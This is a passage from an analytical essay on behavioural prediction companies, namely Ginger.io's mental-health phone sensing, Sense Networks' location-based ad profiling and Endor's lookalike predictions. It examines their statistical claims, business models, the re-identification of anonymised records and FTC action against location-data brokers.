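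In *Behavioral Indicators on a Mobile Sensing Platform Predict Clinically Validated Psychiatric Symptoms*, Place, Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues (2017) tested the app with 73 adults who had at least one symptom of PTSD or depression, a third of them veterans. Each used a study phone for 12 weeks and recorded a short audio diary at least weekly, and a clinician interviewed them at the end. The team included Joshua Feast and other Cogito employees, as well as Pentland.

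The results are given as areas under the curve (AUCs). An AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a symptom than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model for avoiding activities, places or people had an AUC of 0.83, and the one for depressed mood 0.74. Of the models for fatigue and loss of interest, one had an AUC of 0.75 and the other 0.56, but the two figures are swapped between the abstract and the results table, so it is unclear which symptom the app could barely detect.

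Even the better figures are probably too high. Place and colleagues left out participants with borderline symptoms, who are the hardest to classify, but a clinic can't leave them out. For each symptom they tried ten models and reported the one with the best cross-validated score, which favours models that score well by chance. They did not test the selected models on a new group.

The researchers started with 51 million data points and ended with models built on a few simple measures, such as the total for outgoing calls and the number of people texted. They found nothing they could interpret in the motion-sensor data. The record of when the screen was on included incoming notifications, so it did not show when people were using their phones. The model for depressed mood relied on audio diaries that participants had to record themselves, so it was not really passive.

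### Whether the predictions carry over to new people

Place and colleagues called for tests in large clinical samples, and later research gives reason for caution. The GLOBEM benchmark ran 18 algorithms on four datasets, and *PULSE* (2026) reports that many of the depression results were near chance when an algorithm moved from one dataset to another. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites work by Müller and colleagues in which GPS-based predictions were much worse in a large, mixed sample than in a smaller sample of students. Ginger.io likewise had to go from one student residence to hospital patients across the country. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, reports that only 2 percent of passive-sensing studies test their models on outside data.

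Mixing populations can also make a model look better than it is. In *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples*, Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues (2026) pooled smartwatch data from mostly healthy Dutch students and German outpatients with diagnosed depression. Their model reached an AUC of 0.82, but a model given only each person's group reached 0.78. Most of the watch model's performance could therefore have come from telling students from patients. It had a sensitivity of 83 percent and a specificity of 73 percent. In the illustrative clinic of 1,000, that would mean 83 true alerts and 243 false ones, so about 25 percent of alerts would be right.

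Language models may help somewhat. In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one to turn the sensor records into a written description of a person's behaviour, then predict symptoms from that description alone. On a dataset kept out of training, its average error for depression was 3.2 to 9.6 percent lower than that of strong methods without language models, a small improvement compared with the gap that GLOBEM exposed.

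Models built for one person at a time, as Ginger.io's baseline was, avoid part of the problem. In *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) collected up to a year of phone and watch data from patients with recurrent depression. For 8 of the 11 patients with enough data, a personal model was more accurate than assuming each day would match the patient's earlier average, by 0.05 to 1.23 points on a 20-point scale. No type of sensor mattered most for everyone, which counts against fixed rules such as treating less travel as a sign of lethargy. Each model also needed at least 60 days of training data, with the patient rating their mood every evening, whereas Ginger.io allowed a few days.

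### From selling alerts to selling therapy

Ginger.io's first customers were hospitals and drug companies. In 2011 Xconomy reported that Ginger.io's software might help a drug company follow a clinical trial or identify the kind of patient who did well on a medicine. Madan said that knowing which patients did well "can help you market that medication". In that case, the drug company would have benefited more than the patients who supplied the data.

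Ten years later the company, by then called Ginger, provided treatment itself. Members could text a coach at any hour or book a video session with a therapist or psychiatrist, and their employers or health plans paid. Headspace and Ginger's *Ginger and Headspace Will Merge to Meet Escalating Global Demand*, the 2021 merger announcement, reports that Ginger had nearly 700 large employers as customers. It also describes software that analysed chat transcripts, clinical assessments, satisfaction and engagement to help the care team, but does not include phone sensor data among these inputs.

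In *Partner Innovation Spotlight* (2022), published by Cigna, a health insurer that had invested in Ginger, Singh explained that the company tracked depression and anxiety with two standard questionnaires. He added that its data scientists were "working toward measuring mental health without directly surveying the member". Such measurement had been the company's product in 2014, so passive sensing lost its central place at some point between then and 2021. Neither Singh nor the merger announcement gives a date or a reason.

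The economics suggest one explanation. An alert is of little use unless somebody has time to respond, and Ginger's later service provided that person. Health plans also have established ways to pay for therapy sessions, whereas a hospital buying alerts would have wanted the trial evidence that Madan had described. Detection is also harder among employees, because most of them are well at any given time. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* found that, in a mostly healthy sample, phone data improved only modestly on predictions based on people's earlier symptoms.

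Ginger said that anxiety improved by an average of 59 percent and depression by an average of 70 percent among people in its care. It gave no comparison group with these figures, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst, so some would have recovered anyway.

Ginger completed its merger with Headspace, known for its meditation app, in 2021, and the combined company was reportedly valued at $3 billion, according to Hackett in *Digital mental health giants Ginger, Headspace finalize merger*. Headspace has since renamed Ginger as Headspace Care and is moving meditation, coaching, therapy and psychiatry into one app. A member's plan determines which app they use for care.

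### What patients agreed to share

Patients had to opt in to Ginger.io's tracking, and MIT News reported that the app ignored whom they contacted. But to show a patient that they had spoken with two fewer people, the app still had to distinguish one contact from another, perhaps with scrambled phone numbers like those in Madan's student study. GPS data can also reveal a visit to a clinic or a bar.

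A patient who agrees to passive sensing knows that the app will record their location, but may not foresee everything a company could infer from it. They can also forget that the app is running, because they have to do so little. The regular reminders that Pentland's New Deal on Data calls for would help prevent this.

Even volunteers for this kind of research care who sees the results. Place and colleagues asked their volunteers how comfortable they were sharing personal data with different groups, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores were 3.25 for mental-health providers, 1.95 for friends and 1.63 for insurance companies. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* describes a small study in which 90 percent of participants refused to let an app track the distance they travelled.

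HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, covers most health-care providers, health plans, and contractors that handle patient records for them. It would normally have applied when a hospital supplied Ginger.io's app, and it applies to therapy that the company bills to a health plan. It generally doesn't apply to an app that people download themselves, even if the app collects the same data, but consumer-protection law does.

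HIPAA also lets a provider give an insurer the information needed to pay a claim without asking the patient each time, so the insurer can learn that a member is in therapy and for what diagnosis. A health plan needs the employee's permission to give such records to an employer for hiring or promotion decisions. An employer may still receive totals, which in a small office can be enough to guess who is using the service.

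Singh promised members "discreet, confidential support". Ginger's data remained sensitive after phone sensing was no longer central to the business, because its software analysed transcripts of members' chats with coaches about their troubles. The merger announcement advertised "one of the world's largest mental health data sets", built through research with more than 40 medical institutions, and said it had helped improve the service. A patient who joined a hospital study may not have expected to help a company sell therapy to employers, and whether they agreed to it depends on the wording of the consent form.

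HIPAA stops applying once a company removes identifying details from the records. The simpler of the law's two methods for doing this requires deleting nearly all location detail finer than a state, which would remove much of what made Ginger.io's phone data useful.

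## Predicting from location and purchases: Sense Networks and Endor

Sense Networks and Endor compared people with one another, whereas Ginger.io compared patients with their own past behaviour. Sense Networks and Endor sorted people into groups by their recorded behaviour, then took a sample that a client cared about, such as a shop's regulars, and searched for other people with similar records, or lookalikes. Sense Networks used records of where phones and taxis went, and Endor mainly used purchases and other transactions.

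### From location points to tribes

Sense Networks began by studying GPS records of tens of thousands of taxi rides in San Francisco in 2006. *Leaving a Digital Trail* (2008), a New York Times article reprinted in The Tech, reports that the company found people in the financial district went to work early when the stock market was booming and later when it was down. Tony Jebara, the company's chief scientist, described the opposite pattern in a 2009 talk transcribed in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Sense Networks*. He said people came in very early when the market started to drop, "which makes sense". Habits may have changed during the financial crisis, but either pattern is easy to explain, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a pattern is real.

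The company launched two products in June 2008. Citysense was a free phone map that showed in real time where crowds were gathering in San Francisco. The company sold Macrosense, the platform behind it, to businesses. Macrosense could show a retailer where else its customers shopped and where they had been just before they visited, according to TechNewsWorld's *GPS Mapping Shows Where the Action Is*. Greg Skibiski, the chief executive, had first thought of paying people for their data, but he found a payment formula too complicated and offered services like Citysense instead (Fitzgerald, 2008, *Predicting Where You'll Go and What You'll Like*). Fitzgerald also reports that the models did not work for everything the company tried, often because they needed more data.

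A location point is only a latitude, a longitude and a time, so the software first had to work out what kind of place it marked. According to a company description quoted in *At the heart of Sense Networks' technology is the MVE algorithm* (2009), the software gave each place 487,500 characteristics and then compressed them to two, while keeping more than 90 percent of the information. Each place could then be plotted as a dot on a chart, where places with similar activity appeared close together. The 90 percent figure does not measure how accurately the software predicted where people would go next.

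The software then built a profile of each person by combining their movements with company addresses and census data, according to MIT Technology Review. Within a couple of weeks, it could estimate the probability that the person would be at a given type of place, such as a coffee shop, at each hour of the week. The result resembled a grid with 168 rows, one for each hour, and a column for each type of place. The software treated two people with similar grids as alike, even if one lived in San Francisco and the other in New York. By 2009 the company had sorted people into 20 "tribes", including "young and edgy", "weekend mole" and "homebody".

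The company used census data by assuming that people probably live where they spend their evenings and share some of that neighbourhood's demographics. This would be wrong for a bartender or a night-shift nurse. Using demographics also fits awkwardly with the 2009 chapter in which Pentland called them a relatively poor predictor of behaviour and recommended measuring behaviour directly. He used the company's maps to show that San Francisco's behaviour groups mixed surprisingly little, and suggested that advertisers could use this. But the software grouped people partly by where they went, so its groups would tend to go to different places anyway.

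Skibiski told retailers that "for every user you have, there are 10,000 people like them". A retailer would give Sense Networks data about its customers, and the company would run its models and send back the results. Citysense would use the same kind of search to show its users a map of where people like them were spending the evening.

### Pentland's privacy post

Accounts of Pentland's job at Sense Networks differ. Jones (2008), in *Citysense Uses Mobile Data To Pinpoint Night Life Hot Spots*, calls him "chief privacy advocate", the technology writer Om Malik calls him chief privacy officer, and Fitzgerald says he advised on privacy. Of these roles, only the officer would often have the power to stop a product. None of the three writers mentions a decision he made or a power he held.

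Pentland's public role was to explain and promote the company's work. He compared Citysense to drivers pooling their GPS data to avoid traffic jams, and he and the company urged the rest of the industry to adopt his New Deal on Data. Skibiski said in *Reality Mining* (Stepanek, 2009) that MySpace already followed it and Facebook was considering it. But in the New York Times article that The Tech reprinted, Pentland said that phone records could have stopped the SARS epidemic weeks earlier, and that this "trumps minute concerns about privacy".

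Citysense's privacy promises were generous for 2008. Users had to opt in, and the app did not collect e-mail addresses or phone numbers. Skibiski told TechNewsWorld that "people own all their own data in our system", and users could delete either the last 24 hours of it or all of it.

Those rights were of little use to people who did not know the company had data on them. Jebara described a dataset of about 4 million users, which the company had gathered through partnerships as well as its own apps. Taxi passengers and the partners' customers did not have access to the delete button in Citysense.

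Skibiski also promised consumers apps "free of intrusive mobile advertising". Businesses and investors would instead pay for information about trends. The plan suited the company's early backers, who included hedge funds.

### The turn to advertising

By early 2009 the plan included advertisers. Jebara told MIT Technology Review that the company might tell them which tribe went to downtown bars on weekday evenings, so that a billboard screen could show ads suited to that tribe. The information would still be about groups, and he said it would not reveal any individual's whereabouts. Skibiski left that November, after a funding round led by Intel Capital.

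Under a new chief executive, David Petersen, the company began to choose advertisements for individual phones. In AdExchanger's *Sense Networks’ Petersen*, he said his own location trail would reveal that he often travelled to New York, had small children, shopped at Target but not Wal-Mart, and went out on Fridays but not Saturdays. He thought a coupon sent to someone already walking past a shop usually came too late. The company wanted to predict the visit and advertise beforehand.

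In 2012 Sense Networks launched AdMatch, which picked local offers for people, and AudienceSense, which let marketers build their own audience groups or choose from more than 100 ready-made ones, according to Daily Research News' *Sense Networks Launches Mobile Location Tools* (2012). When YP, the online directory company, bought Sense Networks in January 2014, advertisers could target people who lived near a store or had visited a competitor, AdExchanger reported. YP did not disclose the price, and all ten Sense Networks employees joined YP. According to Sense Networks' own description, reproduced by BIIA, it handled 170 billion location points a month and each profile had more than 1,000 attributes.

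Some of those points came from coordinates that mobile apps send when requesting an advertisement. Petersen said that people had opted in and that the data were "anonymously aggregated". In 2008 the company had used "aggregate" for crowds on a map, but a profile with 1,000 attributes attached to one phone describes one person, even without a name.

There is little public evidence that the targeting worked. In the company's first market report, West Coast users clicked on health and fitness deals 24 percent more often than East Coast users, but that doesn't show whether people who resembled an advertiser's customers responded more than other people did. Counting store visits after an advertisement wouldn't show that the targeting worked either, because someone who resembles a burger chain's regulars may have been going there anyway. A randomised trial could have settled the question, as it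 could have for Cogito, but the company does not seem to have published one.

### How Endor found more of the same

Endor applied the same idea to almost any record of human activity. Its chief executive, Yaniv Altshuler, had worked with Pentland at MIT, and the two founded the company with money from Innovation Endeavors, the venture firm of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The MIT News article *Inventing the “Google” for predictive analytics* names Coca-Cola, Mastercard and Walmart as customers and sums up a query to Endor as "Here is an example X, find me more of X."

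Endor (2018) described the method in a white paper for its token sale. The company claims that records of human activity obey mathematical "laws" of social physics, whatever the activity. Its software looks for groups of people whose records depart from a law together. Suppose 30 bank customers who normally have little in common all change their spending in the same week. The software does not identify the reason, but it treats the shared change as a sign of a shared cause and saves the 30 customers as a cluster.

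Endor calculated a statistic, L, from a group's records over periods of 1, 7, 30 and 90 days, and compared it with C, the value the law predicts. A group became a cluster if the deviation, ξ = |L − C|, exceeded a threshold that should rarely be reached by chance. A customer then submitted a list of examples, such as people who had recently taken out a loan. The simplest scoring method ranks everyone else by how many clusters they share with the examples. Endor's version used a neural network it had trained on clusters from all its clients.

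Endor kept the laws and its method of searching for violations as trade secrets. It illustrated the idea with a well-known pattern in networks, in which a few members have very many connections and most have few. A small group whose members are all connected to one another would break that pattern.

The white paper also gives a condition for useful prediction:

I × τ × η > 1

Here I is the number of bits of information a company gains per day, and τ is how long the pattern lasts, in days per bit of change. The learning efficiency, η, is the number of bits of the pattern an algorithm learns by itself divided by the number of bits of data it needs. For example, if customers' habits change by 20 bits a day, τ is 0.05. A shop that gains 10 bits a day then has I × τ = 0.5, so it can keep up only if η is above 2.

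Endor rated the efficiency of deep learning at about 1 and that of its own engine far above 1, but measured neither. An efficiency above 1 means that an algorithm learns more bits than it reads. The extra bits must come from assumptions built into the algorithm. In Endor's case these are the secret laws, so the argument for the product depends on assumptions that outsiders can't check.

In one test, Endor used a week of trades by 178,266 users of an investment platform. It compared its predictions with those of a neural network that an expert had built in two weeks with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. The table shows the percentage of each system's top 100 and top 500 picks that were correct.

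| Prediction | Random guess | Endor, top 100 | TensorFlow, top 100 | Endor, top 500 | TensorFlow, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user becomes a big customer | 7.5 | 37 | 21 | 21 | 19.6 |
| User halves their activity | 11.4 | 21 | 8 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| Big customer stops trading | 1.7 | 10 | 11 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| User buys Apple shares for the first time | 0.5 | 14 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Endor did much better than guessing. On the first two questions, however, its lead over TensorFlow almost disappeared in the longer list, and on the third the two systems did about equally well in both lists. The Apple result is more impressive, although the roughly 50 buyers in Endor's top 500 were only about 6 percent of the 839 people who went on to buy. The comparison also didn't include a simple method, such as ranking users by how much they had traded that week. If that method had done nearly as well,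 a bank would have had little reason to pay for Endor.

### The Twitter test

Endor used its software to search for Islamic State supporters on Twitter. A customer, which MIT News describes as a defence agency, supplied data about 15 million tweets and identified 50 accounts that belonged to the group's activists. It knew of 74 more in the data but withheld their names. In 24 minutes on a laptop, the software flagged 80 accounts, 45 of which were among the 74.

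Its precision was therefore 56 percent (45 of 80), and its recall was 61 percent (45 of 74). The other 35 flagged accounts were not on the customer's list. Endor and MIT News nevertheless both called its false alarm rate "extremely low".

Both descriptions can be right, because a false-positive rate is usually the share of all innocent accounts that software wrongly flags. Endor gives the number of tweets but not the number of accounts, so nobody can calculate that rate. The next table uses three illustrative account totals and treats everyone outside the customer's lists as innocent.

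| Accounts in the data | False-positive rate | Expected hits from 80 random picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.35% | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.035% | 0.06 |

The precision is 56 percent in every row, so nearly half of the flagged accounts were not on the list. Endor's result would be about seven times better than chance with 1,000 accounts and remarkable with 100,000.

A fair judgement also depends on who the 35 were. Some may have been supporters whom the agency had missed, and others may have been journalists or researchers who followed the same events. It also depends on how the agency found its 124 accounts. If it traced contacts from one activist to the next, the accounts would resemble one another because of how they were chosen, and a simple rule that flagged the 50 examples' most frequent contacts might have done as well. MIT News describes the 74 as "extremely well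 hidden", but the white paper suggests only that the customer had not told Endor which accounts they were.

Endor argued that human experts could easily check such a short list. That is a reasonable defence if the experts treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. But a false lookalike match, which in marketing leads to an unwanted offer, here makes someone a subject of a terrorism investigation because of how their account behaved.

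### From licences to tokens

Endor sold annual licences for $250,000 to $1.2 million, mainly to large banks and retailers. It estimated that an average in-house prediction project cost about $1.5 million, so a client with many questions might have found the licence cheap. Small businesses could not afford it, and Endor offered them a system in which anyone could buy single predictions with a cryptocurrency token called EDR.

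The company raised $45 million in 2018 by selling the tokens, according to *Predictive Analytics Company Endor Raises $45 Million in ICO* (Stoler, 2018). Stoler puts its total funding at $50 million, so token buyers supplied about nine tenths of it.

The tokens were also supposed to pay data owners. Most of the price of a prediction would cover cloud computing, and the data owners would share 10 to 25 percent in proportion to how much each had contributed. They would first have to pay tokens to have their data analysed, and would earn them back only if predictions used the data.

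This resembles the market for personal data that Pentland had hoped for, but Endor would not at first pay the people whose behaviour made its early predictions possible. The first data would come from public cryptocurrency records, and the first predictions would help traders. Endor promised that members of the public could later pool their own data under an independent trust. Even then, one person in a dataset of 100,000 people would receive a tiny fraction of a token for each prediction.

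Endor expected predictions to get cheaper as more people joined. It put the price for each of n users at roughly 0.7C/n + 0.3C, where C is the price at launch. The first term is the computing that users share, and the second includes the data owners' cut. Falling prices benefit people who buy predictions, but people who bought tokens as an investment needed demand to grow faster than prices fell. A large token sale shows only that buyers expected this growth.

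It is unclear whether Endor still sells predictions, what EDR is worth now, or how much data owners ever earned from it. Endor Labs, a software-security company, is unrelated.

### What nameless records reveal

Endor advertised that it could make predictions from "fully encrypted" data. In the white paper's example, the bank hashes its records, which means replacing each value with a code. Account 183972 becomes "AjF32sdx" wherever it appears, and the word "Transfer" becomes another fixed code. The codes have to preserve the patterns in the records because Endor analyses those patterns, so anyone looking at the table can still see that one account paid another.

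Hashing short numbers is also weak protection unless the bank adds a secret key. There are only a million six-digit account numbers, so a computer can hash them all and look up the matches. With a key, hashing stops Endor's staff from reading names, but it does not protect customers from the bank, which must turn the codes back into names before it can call anyone. In the article that The Tech reprinted, Deborah Estrin, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that encrypted personal data are still open to subpoenas and to "bullying bosses or spouses".

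Patterns of movement or spending can identify a person even when the records contain no names. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied mobile-phone records and found that four points in space and time were enough to single out 95 percent of people. *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) notes that making the places or times less precise did little to prevent this. In 2015, three years before Endor's token sale, de Montjoye published a similar study of card purchases with Pentland as a co-author. It covered three months of nameless records from 1.1 million people, and four purchases were enough to single out 90 percent of them.

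More recent location data can reveal even more. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) recovered the real dates and places for an anonymised dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan. Knowing one point from a person's movements was enough to single out about 13 percent of people, and knowing two was enough for about 97 percent.

An attacker who has singled out a trail can name its owner only with outside information, such as a dated photograph or a receipt, that matches the records closely enough. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes a test of seven attack methods on real datasets. The best method identified only about 20 percent of people, partly because the two sets of records did not line up in space and time. The studies by de Montjoye and colleagues measure what a well-informed attacker could do, and most attackers know less. But a spouse or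 an employer often knows several places where a person has been, and when.

One defence is to give each person a new identifier every few hours. The 2015 survey cites work by Song and colleagues in which changing identifiers every six hours substantially reduced the share of unique trails. Sense Networks could not have used this defence for its advertising profiles, because it had to recognise the same phone from week to week. Petersen told AdExchanger that the company could work with any anonymous identifier as long as it was persistent.

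### American action against location sellers

A phone's location at night usually points to its owner's home, and public records may then supply the owner's name, as Clym explains. Daytime locations can be more sensitive. The New York Times investigated a leaked file of phone locations and found that anyone with the data could see visits to places of worship, psychiatrists' offices and methadone clinics.

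The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has started to treat some sales of such data as illegal. It accused the data broker X-Mode of failing to ensure that people had properly consented. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the FTC also alleged that X-Mode kept selling the data of people who had opted out on their phones, which let its customers keep profiling them for advertising. In January 2024 the FTC announced an order barring X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, from selling sensitive location data. It brought similar cases against the brokers Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla that December.

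These cases would matter to a company trying to build Sense Networks' advertising business today, because it would need to know how every app that supplied coordinates had asked for permission. They matter less to a business like Endor's, because a bank that analyses its own customers' records isn't selling their locations. Individual consent also does little to limit conclusions drawn from groups. Marc Rotenberg, who then ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued in the 2008 article reprinted by The Tech that privacy protection should cover the effects of data collection on groups as well as on individuals. A bank customer who refuses to be used as an example in a query can still be ranked by comparing their records with those of people who agreed.
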